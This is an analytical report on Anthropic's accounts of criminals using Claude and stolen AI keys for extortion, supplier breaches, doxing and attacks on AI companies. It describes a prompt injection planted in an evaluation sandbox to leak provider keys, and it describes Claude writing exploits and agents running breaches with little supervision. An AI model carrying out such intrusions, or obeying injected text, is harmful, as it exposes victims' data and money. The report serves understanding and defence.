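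Hackers have used the name ShinyHunters since 2019. Krebs (2026), in *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site*, writes that criminals living in France ran most of the group at first. As police arrested them, others took over the name, and by September 2026 a teenager in Jordan controlled it. The FBI links the group to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in extortion payments, according to Ticong (2026), in *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches*. Krebs reports that the group extorted that much in 2026 alone. These totals are for ShinyHunters as a whole, and Anthropic does not say how much the operators it caught had earned.

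ShinyHunters practised "pay or leak" extortion, as GTG-2002 had in 2025, threatening to publish stolen data unless the victim paid. From May to October 2026, the group had a public website with entries for nearly 100 organisations, each with samples of the stolen files and an invitation to discuss payment. If a victim did not negotiate within seven days, the group published everything on a separate blog. The FBI's *ShinyHunters* (2026), a public warning issued that May, describes threatening calls and messages to victims and their families, and in some cases swatting (making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home).

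The FBI also warns that such extortionists make "real or exaggerated claims" about what they have. Exaggerating can help them frighten victims into paying, so any claim in Anthropic's account that rests only on the operators' word warrants caution.

### Why several operators share one label

Anthropic found several clusters of activity, each with its own tools and ways of working. It concluded from their approaches and aims that they belonged to "the same overall operation". But it calls the operators only "suspected" affiliates, and the published evidence for the link is thin. The main evidence is that the clusters followed the same sequence of steps, from collecting logins to extortion, but many unconnected criminals work in roughly this order. Anthropic may have better evidence that it has not released.

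Google's security company Mandiant was more cautious about attributing similar attacks in January 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Mandiant tracked them under several labels because some of the attackers might have been imitating ShinyHunters. After one set of intrusions, an extortion email did not match anything Mandiant knew about the group, which suggested that different people might be involved.

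After Anthropic published its report, the ShinyHunters name became even less reliable for identifying the group. By 9 October the authorities had detained at least three suspects in different countries, according to *FBI touts another ShinyHunters arrest in response to data breach* (Greig, 2026). Several rivals then claimed to be ShinyHunters. A new leak site appeared on 23 November, but the group's return was still unverified two days later, according to *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site* (Ofonagoro, 2026). In December the security company Cyble judged that the real group was behind the site and that two of the rivals were imposters, according to *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

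"Suspected affiliates" is therefore a sensible description. It is safer to think of GTG-50014 as a set of similar criminals who are probably connected in some way than as a gang with a leader. The Hacker News applied the label to one French-speaking operator, but Anthropic uses it for all the clusters. More than one person carried out the breaches below.

### From exposed logins to money

Most of the intrusions began with a login that somebody had already exposed. For example, a programmer who writes a booking app for the veterinary clinics might leave the clinics' database password in the app's code. Anyone who downloads the app could then take it apart and find the password.

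The French-speaking operator searched for such mistakes in 1.8 million Android apps. An automatic system downloaded the apps from several app stores, searched their code for passwords and keys, and sent those it verified to a chat group, sorted into more than 100 types. A second system collected programmers' access tokens, which work in place of passwords, for a code-sharing site. Together, the systems supplied the logins for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic connects with this operator.

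A person spending one minute on each app would need about 15 years of full-time work to check them all. But programs that search code for forgotten passwords existed before AI agents, so the scale of the search mostly reflects what ordinary automation can do. Anthropic does not say how many of the apps contained a working password, or how much of the system Claude had built.

Anthropic divides the sequence that followed into eight steps, which the table combines into six. Anthropic describes Claude's part much more specifically in some steps than in others.

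| Step | What the affiliates did | Claude's part, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Find logins | Searched apps, code and websites, and tricked employees by phone and email | Helped operators scan for targets faster |
| Test them | Checked which logins worked and what they would sell for | Not described separately |
| Spread | Used one login to get others with more access | Examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, and helped create more powerful tokens |
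| Copy and store data | Moved databases to their own storage, organised by victim | Built tools for copying data in bulk, and in one breach did nearly all the work |
| Keep access | Created new logins that would still work after the victim changed the old ones | Not described separately |
| Make money | Sold data and access, stole money directly, and extorted victims | Helped one operator develop a shop for stolen card data |

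Claude probably contributed most inside the victims' networks. Much of its work there was vibe hacking in the narrower sense, with goals as vague as using a certain login or getting data from a long list of targets. Anthropic says the operators often did not understand the systems they were attacking.

The shop in the last row belonged to the French-speaking operator. It sold stolen payment card records with the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses, under a web address that imitated the French national police. Anthropic thinks the police name was branding, not a trap for victims. The operator also built a searchable service from several stolen French datasets, which included about 400,000 telecoms customer records with bank account details. The operator left a server address and several access codes of their own exposed.

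### Confirmed thefts and attackers' claims

Anthropic names none of the victims, so outsiders cannot match its cases with the organisations on ShinyHunters' websites. In this table, "reported as fact" means that Anthropic states something in its own voice. Such statements are better evidence than an extortionist's claims because Anthropic could see much of what Claude did and was in contact with victims, but no victim has publicly confirmed these accounts.

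| Target | Reported as fact | Only claimed, or not stated |
|---|---|---|
| A technology provider | The operators stole more than a terabyte of data, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records | Whether the company paid |
| An airline | They got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records | Whether they copied the records |
| An energy company | No specific theft or damage | They claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes |
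| A software provider | They took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations | What the data contained |
| Another software provider | They took data from thousands of its customer organisations | What the data contained |

The operators put the technology provider's data on a public website to press the company for a ransom, a clear example of pay or leak. In the airline case, Anthropic reports only access to a database with tens of millions of records, which does not establish that anyone took them.

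The claim about the car chargers would be the most alarming part of the case if it were true, because it concerns equipment in people's homes, but Anthropic does not say that anyone tested it. One attacker also said that two of the companies they had broken into and extorted had paid them bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000.

### Two breaches through software suppliers

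One of the suspected affiliates appeared to specialise in breaking into software providers to steal the records of the businesses that use them. For example, veterinary clinics might keep their customer records with a company that provides online booking software to hundreds of small businesses. An intruder who breaks into that company may be able to copy all of those businesses' records without attacking any of them directly.

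This affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted the data of roughly 200 customer organisations. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's cloud services from more than 40 corporate tenants (each tenant is one organisation's separate area within a cloud service). Shao (2026) explains in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* that such tokens can let an attacker use the services as a legitimate user without knowing the password. The tokens could therefore have led to another 40 break-ins, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone used them.

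Anthropic links a time of about 34 hours to the theft of the tokens and adds that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". It is less clear whether "the work" means that theft or the whole breach. Shao applies the statement to the theft of the 200 customers' data as well. Anthropic gives no percentage and does not explain how it judged the agents' share, so "nearly all" is no more precise than the 80–90% it reported for GTG-1002.

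The other supplier breach affected many more organisations, but Anthropic describes a smaller role for Claude in it. Claude helped the attacker understand the supplier's systems, create powerful tokens and build tools that could collect data from many customers at once. Anthropic does not say that agents ran this breach. The number of organisations affected probably depended more on how many customers the supplier had than on how independently Claude worked.

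Shao concludes from the September report that less valuable companies become worth attacking if agents do most of the work, whereas hackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because each attack took a lot of effort. This is plausible, though the airline and the technology provider would have attracted criminals anyway. The supplier breaches expose smaller companies for a different reason. Once the attackers were inside the supplier, it hardly mattered whether a particular customer was worth attacking on its own.

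### How fast the breaches were

In one case, an affiliate with a single stolen developer token gained full administrative control of a company's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another, at a business software company, bulk data theft came within hours of the first access.

Anthropic later summarises such results as "breaches completed in two to three hours". That does not quite fit the first example, where the operators went on to collect data after gaining control. The times also start once the attackers had a working login, so they exclude the search for one, which may have taken much longer.

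CyberScoop says these cases show how AI shortens criminal timelines. It probably does, since Claude can read an unfamiliar system's documentation and write a script for it in minutes. But Anthropic doesn't say how long the same criminals take without Claude, and a skilled intruder with a good token could also be quick. Either way, three hours leaves the victim little time to notice the stolen token, work out what it gives access to and cancel it.

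### Compared with the extortion case of August 2025

GTG-2002 and the suspected affiliates both pressured victims by threatening to publish stolen data. They also both searched for weaknesses indiscriminately and broke into organisations they knew little about.

In both this case and GTG-2002, Claude made up for what the criminals did not know about each victim, such as how its network was arranged and where it kept its valuable data. That is different from making up for a lack of hacking skill. Someone who searches 1.8 million apps for passwords is unlikely to be a beginner, even if Claude wrote much of the code. The later case is therefore no better evidence than GTG-2002 that Claude can turn a complete novice into a successful extortionist.

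The attacks through suppliers are the most important difference. GTG-2002 attacked at least 17 organisations separately, whereas one breach in the later case gave access to the data of about 200. The method is new in Anthropic's reports, but ShinyHunters claimed in 2024 to have stolen data from many customers of the cloud company Snowflake. Claude may have made this existing method faster and easier.

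GTG-2002 also appears to have been one person, while GTG-50014 was several people with separate tools. Banning a lone extortionist's account can interrupt the whole operation, at least temporarily. When there are several operators, the others can continue after one is banned, and if one of them has already sold a stolen login, the buyer can still use it.

The organised resale is new as well. Claude's "profit plans" for GTG-2002 included selling data to other criminals, but Anthropic did not report any sales. The later operators graded logins by resale value, kept stolen databases ready for reuse and had channels for selling them. Some also used AI keys stolen from victims to run their attacks. A company that pays these operators to keep its data private has little reason to trust them, because they could easily sell the same data.

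Claude seems to have played a smaller part in the extortion itself in the later case. For GTG-2002, Claude worked out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic describes nothing similar for the suspected affiliates and does not give the size of their demands. They may not have needed the help, since ShinyHunters had years of practice at extortion. The group may also have had professional advice. Krebs reports that federal investigators believe at least one executive at an American consulting firm helped run the group's extortion website, although nobody at the firm had been charged by 19 October.

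## September 2026: attacks run on stolen access to AI

One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The targets included a French retail chain, which the attacker broke into, and a non-profit that had already been breached.

Anthropic describes three further cases involving stolen access to AI. GTG-50020 is a criminal who attacked AI companies, GTG-50021 is a group that sold fake access to Claude, and GTG-50029 is a hacktivist who worked for a month using only other people's keys.

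### Why criminals want AI keys

According to Anthropic, a stolen AI key is useful to a thief in three ways. The thief can sell it, the owner pays for any attacks run with it, and the activity appears under the owner's name in Anthropic's records.

Stolen access can cost victims a lot of money. In March 2026 somebody stole a key from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. METR (2026) says the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR lost no money because the model's developer had given it the credits, but most victims get a bill. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google's Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access.

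METR's case also shows how well a thief's activity can blend in with the owner's. METR often runs very large tests, so its staff were used to heavy traffic and strange error messages, and because its credits were free, there was no bill to alarm anyone. The veterinary clinics from the earlier example would probably notice sooner, because their chat assistant answers only a modest number of appointment questions and a sudden jump in cost would stand out. A heavy user's key is therefore more useful to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

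Thieves also take session tokens, which keep a person logged in to a website. With a stolen token, a thief can skip the password and the second login step. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses data that malware stole from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The data appeared on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026, and Okta, which sells login software, found thousands of session tokens in it that still worked.

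### The resale market and GTG-50021

Anthropic says that some criminal groups increasingly break into systems only to steal access to AI. They often sell this access to brokers, who supply resellers, and the resellers use up one stolen key after another. Muncaster reports that Mandiant has seen a similar division of labour and calls the resellers "LLM Mixers" (an LLM is a large language model, such as Claude).

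Stolen access sells for much less than the retail price. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) mentions an unlimited plan for about $60 a month from a service that Google believes runs on stolen keys. The news site Techzine reports that the sellers in one earlier campaign charged 40 to 60% less than retail. It also reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026, which could mean that more people wanted stolen accounts or that AI companies had made them harder to get.

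Some of the buyers may just be people who want cheap AI. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, took advantage of them by advertising discounted access to Claude and secretly passing their requests to a different AI model. The software it gave them also stole the login details for their Anthropic accounts. The group then sold those details to other resellers.

In a similar scheme, criminals offered malware disguised as downloads of popular AI tools, including Claude Code, and used it to steal every login on the victim's computer. If a victim replaced a key that had stopped working, the malware sent the new one to the criminals too.

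Anthropic does not say how many people GTG-50021 deceived, how much it earned or which model it supplied. It also doesn't mention any work that Claude did for the group. The case therefore differs from the others in the hacking section, because the group exploited Claude's name and its users' accounts more than the model's abilities.

### GTG-50020: from hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal, or possibly several, who used to attack hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one attack, GTG-50020 took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

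The actor then turned to the AI industry, starting with a company that used an automated system to evaluate AI. The system ran in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep what happens inside it from affecting anything else. The actor planted instructions in the sandbox that caused it to expose the login details it held, including the company's keys for several AI providers. This technique, called "prompt injection", works because an AI model may treat text it is given to read as instructions to follow.

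The actor's attack software switched automatically to the stolen keys and kept attacking both this company and unrelated targets, so the company was probably paying for attacks on its own systems.

Next, the actor used similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic says the actor had found one method that worked and repeated it against each company with small changes, but does not say how many attempts succeeded. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, therefore rightly says only that the campaign "targeted" these companies.

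The actor's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and Anthropic says all of them failed. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it is also best placed to know who has used its unreleased models.

Anthropic does not explain why the actor wanted this model. An unreleased model may be better at hacking than the ones on sale, and a criminal could also sell access to it. The actor may also have wanted a version with fewer protections, which outside testers sometimes get. METR, for example, says its most closely guarded keys include some for non-public models and some for models without the usual safeguards. A company that evaluates AI would be a sensible place to look for such keys.

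METR itself came under attack in early May 2026. Somebody had warned it about hackers who appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models (the most advanced ones). The hackers used agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff, but METR found no sign that they had reached any non-public data. The case sounds a lot like GTG-50020, but there is no way to tell whether the two are connected, because METR does not name the hackers and Anthropic neither names the thirty companies nor dates the attacks.

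In a separate case that April, a small group from a private online forum reportedly gained access to the restricted model Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited test release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. If the story is accurate, GTG-50020's goal was less far-fetched than its dozen failures might suggest.

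### GTG-50029: one hacktivist and a searchable list of people

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, think tanks and media organisations, along with companies that supply their software. The hacktivist had built a program that searched public software packages for API keys that developers had left in them by mistake. The program tested the keys and rotated its requests among those that worked, which mixed the hacktivist's traffic with the legitimate owners' traffic.

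Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had breached at least 14 of them. It does not name the political movement concerned. In *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations*, a story for the French technology site Clubic, Loupia (2026) identifies the movement as the French far right and says that one of the breached organisations was a political party.

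The hacktivist stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party members and donors. They also stole a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' application records, some of them from minors. From a platform for managing political campaigns, they took about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions. While looking for editorial staff's logins at one media outlet, the hacktivist added code to its website that collected technical details about thousands of visitors' browsers. Many of the people affected by these attacks were not politicians or activists.

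In at least four cases, the hacktivist got in through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The websites' owners could hardly have installed an update for a flaw that nobody had reported. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit. Later in the same report, Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on an "entirely novel technique". That can be true of the WordPress attacks if a new flaw of a familiar kind doesn't count as a new technique.

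The hacktivist built a search engine for doxing that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older data breaches, including national health identifiers and information from the justice system. The hacktivist published it on the dark web, where anyone could look up people linked to the movement by name. A separate site held encrypted archives of the data taken from each victim.

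The number of people exposed is uncertain. *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026) mentions thousands of people linked to a French political party or to the magazine *Frontières*. That is far fewer than the tens of millions of rows, but one person can appear in many rows. The older breaches probably also included many people who had nothing to do with the movement.

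Anthropic stresses that one person created the whole platform, and presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced attackers. The platform is an impressive amount of work for one person in a short campaign. But Anthropic doesn't say what this hacktivist could do before using Claude, and somebody who builds their own scanner may already have been a good programmer.

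### Attack software that anyone can download

GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 also used attack frameworks that anyone can download for free. Anthropic names one, PentAGI. These frameworks are ready-made orchestration software that legitimate security testers can also use.

Klein considered this software the hardest part of GTG-1002's system to build, but Anthropic now says public frameworks reproduce "much of the same scaffolding". If so, what recently took a state-sponsored group a lot of skilled work is now much easier for everyone else.

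The June 2026 study argues that orchestration, not technical skill, separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. That distinction will become less useful as more attackers download orchestration tools. How they use the tools should then matter more, including which targets they choose and whether they start with working logins.

Some attackers still do their own programming alongside the frameworks. GTG-50029 built a scanner and a search engine, and GTG-50020 had a separate workflow in which the operator listed the targets and agents looked for ways in. Anthropic does not say how well either actor would have done with the downloaded software alone.

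Such a framework also needs a model to run on, and running several agents for days can be expensive. Attackers can avoid this expense by using stolen keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool that criminals sell on forums and that runs on stolen keys, according to the security company Bitsight. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a similar product that Google found. It combined open-source tools with ordinary commercial models, including Google's own Gemini, although its sellers advertised it as a custom-made AI for hackers. The pattern in Anthropic's cases is therefore probably common and probably affects other companies' models too.

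### What account bans can still do

Banning an account is a simple remedy if the attacker opened it. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 lost access to Claude when Anthropic banned their accounts, at least until they could open new ones. But an attacker who uses the veterinary clinics' key is using the clinics' account. Disabling the key stops the attacker from using it, but also shuts down the clinics' chat assistant until they install a new key. An attacker with a supply of keys, like GTG-50029, can switch to another.

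Stolen keys may also give attackers more time. The hacktivist's campaign lasted a month, and the ShinyHunters affiliate and METR's thief each had about three weeks. By comparison, Graham said Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed attack. These are too few cases to establish a pattern, and GTG-1002 may have been easier to spot because it was a much busier operation.

Anthropic can check the name on an account, but its classifiers also examine the requests themselves, and a request to break into a think tank looks the same whoever is paying for it. Anthropic presumably found these operations this way, although it does not explain its method. Blocking harmful requests is a better remedy than banning accounts when attackers use stolen keys, because it still works after they change keys.

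Neither remedy helps once an attacker moves to another company's model. Paquette reports that the hacktivist used at least one Chinese AI as well as Claude. Techzine describes a group linked to China that runs open models on computers it has hacked, where no AI company can monitor the requests.

The June study looked at banned accounts, so it may have missed attackers who used only stolen keys, since they may have had no account of their own to ban. If it missed many of them, it could underestimate how common attacks like GTG-50029's are.

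Anthropic advises owners of AI keys to protect them as carefully as the other passwords and keys their live systems depend on, and to buy access only through authorised channels. METR has since begun to monitor its keys for unusual use and, where possible, to set alerts for high spending.

Anthropic says that GTG-50020 "never compromised Anthropic's own systems", and that the ShinyHunters affiliates did not either. Both groups stole keys from Anthropic's customers. The other two cases are consistent with this, since GTG-50029 found keys in public software packages and GTG-50021 took logins from its customers' computers. AI companies can still limit the damage from thefts outside their own systems, for example by letting customers cap the spending on a key. When METR's key was stolen, there was no way to set a cap on keys of that type.

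## How much of the work attackers left to Claude

At the end of its September 2026 account of hacking, Anthropic compares how independently Claude worked in the different cases. It describes a range and does not define categories, but its examples fall into four levels:

- Advice and code: Claude answers questions or writes software, and a person decides how to use the result.
- Directed execution: Claude runs commands in victims' systems, and a person chooses each target.
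- Long-running agents: several agents attack several victims at once, for hours or days, with little supervision.
- Scheduled jobs: software starts the work at set times, with nobody present.

The order reflects how little human attention the work needs, not how difficult it is. A scheduled job that renews a stolen login every night runs unsupervised, but it requires no judgement, and programmers wrote such jobs long before AI agents existed. It is much harder for an agent to find its way through an unfamiliar network.

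### Where each case fits

Anthropic assigned the levels for the September 2026 groups, except "directed execution" for GTG-10007. That level and the others in the table are inferences from Anthropic's descriptions. The table omits GTG-50021, the fake reseller, because Anthropic mentions no hacking that Claude did for it.

| Case | Reported in | Level | Reported fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector of camera passwords | March 2025 | Advice and code | Claude rewrote the actor's tool and wrote scripts |
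| Novice malware author | March 2025 | Advice and code | Claude helped turn a simple script generator into a malware builder |
| GTG-5004, ransomware seller | August 2025 | Advice and code | Claude wrote ransomware for the seller to advertise |
| Russian-speaking developer | August 2025 | Advice and code | Claude wrote malware that ran without it |
| Chinese-linked campaign in Vietnam | August 2025 | Advice and code | Claude served as adviser, programmer and analyst |
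| GTG-2002, extortionist | August 2025 | Directed execution | Claude Code worked inside victims' networks while the hacker directed it |
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | November 2025 | Between directed execution and long-running agents | Claude worked on several targets at once, but people approved each break-in |
| GTG-20006, Russian-linked espionage | September 2026 | Directed execution | A person made each targeting decision |
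| GTG-20006 | September 2026 | Scheduled jobs | Jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from cloud storage |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking team | September 2026 | Directed execution | The operators took part in break-ins themselves |
| GTG-10007 | September 2026 | Scheduled jobs | Thirteen agents collected public material |
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | September 2026 | Long-running agents | Agents did "nearly all of the work" in one operation |
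| GTG-50020, attacker of AI companies | September 2026 | Long-running agents | Agents attacked websites without supervision |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist | September 2026 | Long-running agents | Software managed agents that scouted targets and checked findings |

GTG-1002 is the hardest case to classify because it combined parallel attacks with human approval of the main steps. In the two examples where Anthropic gives times, Claude's share of the work took at most six hours, which is short compared with the longest operations of 2026.

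GTG-2002 may belong higher in the table. In the simulated documents for that case, Anthropic notes that the hacker had "disabled confirmations" and wanted Claude to move on to the next victim once it had finished with one. Claude Code may have worked for long stretches without asking the hacker anything. But Anthropic later wrote that people were very much in the loop in this case, and a simulation is weak evidence about such details.

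### One operation at several levels

GTG-20006 appears twice because Anthropic uses it as an example of two different levels. An intrusion consists of many tasks, and a spy may want to choose which ministry to attack but automate login renewal.

Other groups also directed some tasks more closely than others. Anthropic lists GTG-50020 among the most autonomous operations, yet it calls one of the group's workflows "human-directed". In that workflow, the operator defined the scope of each attack before the agents began. In another, agents found and exploited weaknesses in websites without supervision. GTG-10007's operators let reconnaissance and the search for software flaws continue while they were away, but worked alongside Claude once they were inside a network.

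The levels therefore describe tasks better than they describe groups. Calling an operation autonomous because of its most autonomous part can mislead, since that part may have been a small share of the work.

### Has autonomy risen steadily?

Read in order of publication, the reports seem to show a steady rise in how much of the work attackers left to Claude. Klein told CyberScoop in November 2025 that attackers were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations in March of that year, and that after Claude Code came out, they used it to produce scripts faster. He called GTG-1002 "the most autonomous misuse we've seen". In its September 2026 report, Anthropic titled the hacking section "From assistant to orchestrator" and wrote that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the operations described there.

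The two best-known figures describe different things, although they appear to show a rise in the share of work done by AI. The November 2025 figure, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", covers a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, most of which the group failed to break into. The September 2026 figure, that AI agents did "nearly all" of the work, covers all or part of one successful breach of a software supplier. A single success is likely to look more automated than a whole campaign, which also includes the attempts where Claude got stuck and a person had to step in.

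Anthropic has not published how it calculated either figure, so "nearly all" could mean 99% or 85%, and 85% would not be a rise.

A case from outside Anthropic's reports shows that estimates of Claude's share of the work depend heavily on what is counted. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* describes findings by the research firm Gambit Security about a lone hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to the agencies' computers. The hacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session.

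This hacker would rank just below GTG-1002 by the percentage of work left to Claude. The two look much further apart in how often a person stepped in, since Anthropic estimated that people made only four to six critical decisions in each of GTG-1002's attacks. That comparison is rough, because a prompt may be no more than the word "continue". But it shows that someone can leave most of the commands to an AI model and still steer it constantly. The Mexican attacks came after GTG-1002's, so later attacks are not always more autonomous.

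Ordinary misuse changed much less than the well-known cases. Guru and colleagues saw more users of low or medium skill asking for help with live operations, but the concentration on the early stages of an attack "remained stable" over the year to March 2026. Most people in their study had used Claude Code, so they had access to an agent, but they mainly used it to prepare attacks.

Even without the percentages, the table shows a change in the most autonomous known attacks. Both March 2025 cases are at the lowest level, whereas in September 2026 Anthropic described three separate operations in which agents worked on several victims with minimal supervision.

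Part of this increase may come from better detection, and Anthropic chooses its cases because they are notable. The reports therefore support only the claim that the most autonomous attacks Anthropic knows about have become more autonomous and more common. They don't show that the average attacker leaves more to Claude each year, or that the rise has been steady.

### What people kept for themselves

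According to Anthropic, people kept "the decisions that matter most to them", such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. This is broadly true of the earlier cases too, but some of these decisions now take people less time.

GTG-1002's operators entered their targets, and a person chose each target for GTG-20006. Other attackers chose targets much more broadly. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies with variations of one method, so its main choice seems to have been the industry. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates often attacked whichever organisations had exposed a login, and GTG-10007's scans automatically added new targets to the list. People still set the direction in these cases, but one decision could cover dozens of organisations.

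The August 2025 report seems to contradict the idea that people still made these decisions, since Anthropic wrote there that AI "makes both strategic and tactical decisions about targeting, exploitation, and monetization". The details of GTG-2002 only partly support this claim. The hacker had written rules for ranking targets, so Claude was at least partly applying someone else's priorities. Claude's ransom calculations and profit plans probably influenced the hacker a good deal, but Anthropic does not describe Claude negotiating with a victim or collecting a payment in any of the hacking cases.

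Spies and hacktivists don't usually want money, but they also have to decide how to use what they steal. GTG-1002 appears to have passed its access to other teams, and the hacktivist published a searchable database of people.

The way attackers review results has changed the most. In November 2025, Anthropic said the need to check Claude's claims was an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Several groups in the September 2026 report had automated some of that checking. GTG-10007 tried its exploits on copies of the products, and GTG-50020's human-directed workflow tested whether each finding gave access. The hacktivist had agents vet findings from different AI models.

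Such tests are less useful for judging a stolen document's value, which may be why people still reviewed stolen data. Anthropic doesn't say how many false results the automatic checks missed, so it is hard to tell how much of the earlier obstacle remains.

### Why more autonomy does not always mean more harm

Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but the severity of a breach depends on many other things. In the veterinary clinics example, an agent with the receptionist's password can at first see only the appointment calendar. With an administrator's password, the same agent could immediately copy every customer record without being any more autonomous.

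GTG-10007's thirteen collection agents were among the most autonomous in the reports, since they worked on a schedule with nobody present. But they gathered mostly public material, so they probably did less direct harm than almost any of the break-ins. The two breaches of software suppliers by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also suggest that greater autonomy did not mean greater harm, since Claude apparently had the smaller role in the one that exposed far more organisations.

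Anthropic also says that a human "directed every step" in several of the most serious compromises, but does not say which ones. That description does not fit one obvious candidate, GTG-20006's theft of national identity records in North Africa, because the operators stepped in mainly to revise Claude's instructions. The supplier breaches better support the general point.

Autonomy and harm are still related. An agent that can attack thirty companies in four days will usually do more damage than one that needs constant help with a single company. Anthropic's June 2026 risk score combines the two, and GTG-1002 received the maximum with only a handful of confirmed break-ins. If Anthropic is right to distinguish autonomy from harm, separate scores would be more informative.

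### How cheaper labour creates new targets

Autonomy could also increase harm indirectly, by making more victims worth attacking. Anthropic argues that it reduces the cost of an attack while leaving the possible earnings "largely unchanged", so "previously marginal targets" become viable.

Suppose a criminal is considering extorting the small chain of veterinary clinics. They would demand $10,000, and one in ten victims of this kind pays, so an attack earns $1,000 on average. The criminal values their time at $50 an hour. These numbers are all invented.

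| | By hand | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal's time | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| Cost of that time | $2,000 | $200 |
| Cost of using AI | $0 | $100 |
| Average earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average profit or loss | $1,000 loss | $700 profit |

The clinics are now worth attacking, although they have not become richer or less secure. A large hospital group that would bring in $50,000 on average was already worth attacking by hand, even if the work took ten times as long. Agents only make that attack more profitable.

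The argument holds even if agents do only part of the work. With these numbers, the attack on the clinics is profitable if it takes less than 18 hours of the criminal's time. Directed execution could be enough to stay under that limit, so the cost of attacks may fall even if full autonomy remains rare.

The work that people still do limits the effect. If checking the stolen files and negotiating with the clinics takes 20 hours, the attack costs $1,100 and is no longer worthwhile. Earnings may also fall. If so many criminals attack small businesses that only one victim in fifty pays, the average attack earns $200, less than the $300 it costs with agents. A stolen AI key would save the criminal $100, but the attack would then only break even.

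Anthropic has not published attackers' costs or typical earnings, so we can't estimate how many real organisations have become worth attacking. There is some evidence that the same economics apply to fraud. Shao describes a China-based app studio in the September report. The studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Because each conversation took so little labour, the studio didn't need to be selective about its victims, though it still paid gig workers to appear on live video calls.

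## Scale, targets and types of attacker compared

If agents make more organisations worth attacking, later operations should have more victims than earlier ones. Anthropic's reports contain many figures that seem relevant, from the 17 organisations of August 2025 to the "thousands" of September 2026, but few of them are counts of the same thing.

### What the counts measure

The table covers the main break-in campaigns, with a blank wherever Anthropic gives no figure or date. It leaves out the March 2025 cases, which have no victim figures, as well as the ransomware seller and the fake reseller GTG-50021. The breach totals for GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 are rough counts from the details of each case. GTG-20006's dates come from Microsoft.

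| Operation | When | Type of actor | Organisations targeted | Organisations breached | Downstream victims (suppliers' customers) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam campaign | Ended by August 2025 | Chinese-linked spies | | | | 9 months |
| GTG-2002 | About spring to summer 2025 | Lone extortionist | At least 17 | | | About a month |
| GTG-1002 | September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored spies | About 30 | "A handful" | | 1–4 hours in one example of a break-in |
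| GTG-20006 | February to at least July 2026 | Russian-linked spies | More than 20 | About 12 | | |
| GTG-10007 | | Chinese-speaking team | About 50 | 2 or 3 | | |
| GTG-50014, first supplier breach | | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | | 1 | About 200 | About 34 hours for the theft of login tokens |
| GTG-50014, second supplier breach | | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | | 1 | Thousands | |
| GTG-50014, breach with a developer's token | | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | | 1 | | About 3 hours to full control |
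| GTG-50020, campaign against AI companies | | Criminal | About 30 | | | About 4 days |
| GTG-50029 | Spring 2026 | Lone hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 | | A month |

Such counts can differ widely for the same attack. Suppose an intruder scans 1,000 chains of veterinary clinics, looks closely at 50, tries to break into 20, gets into four and extorts three. One of the four also sells booking software to 300 other clinics. A report could accurately give the size of this operation as any of these six numbers.

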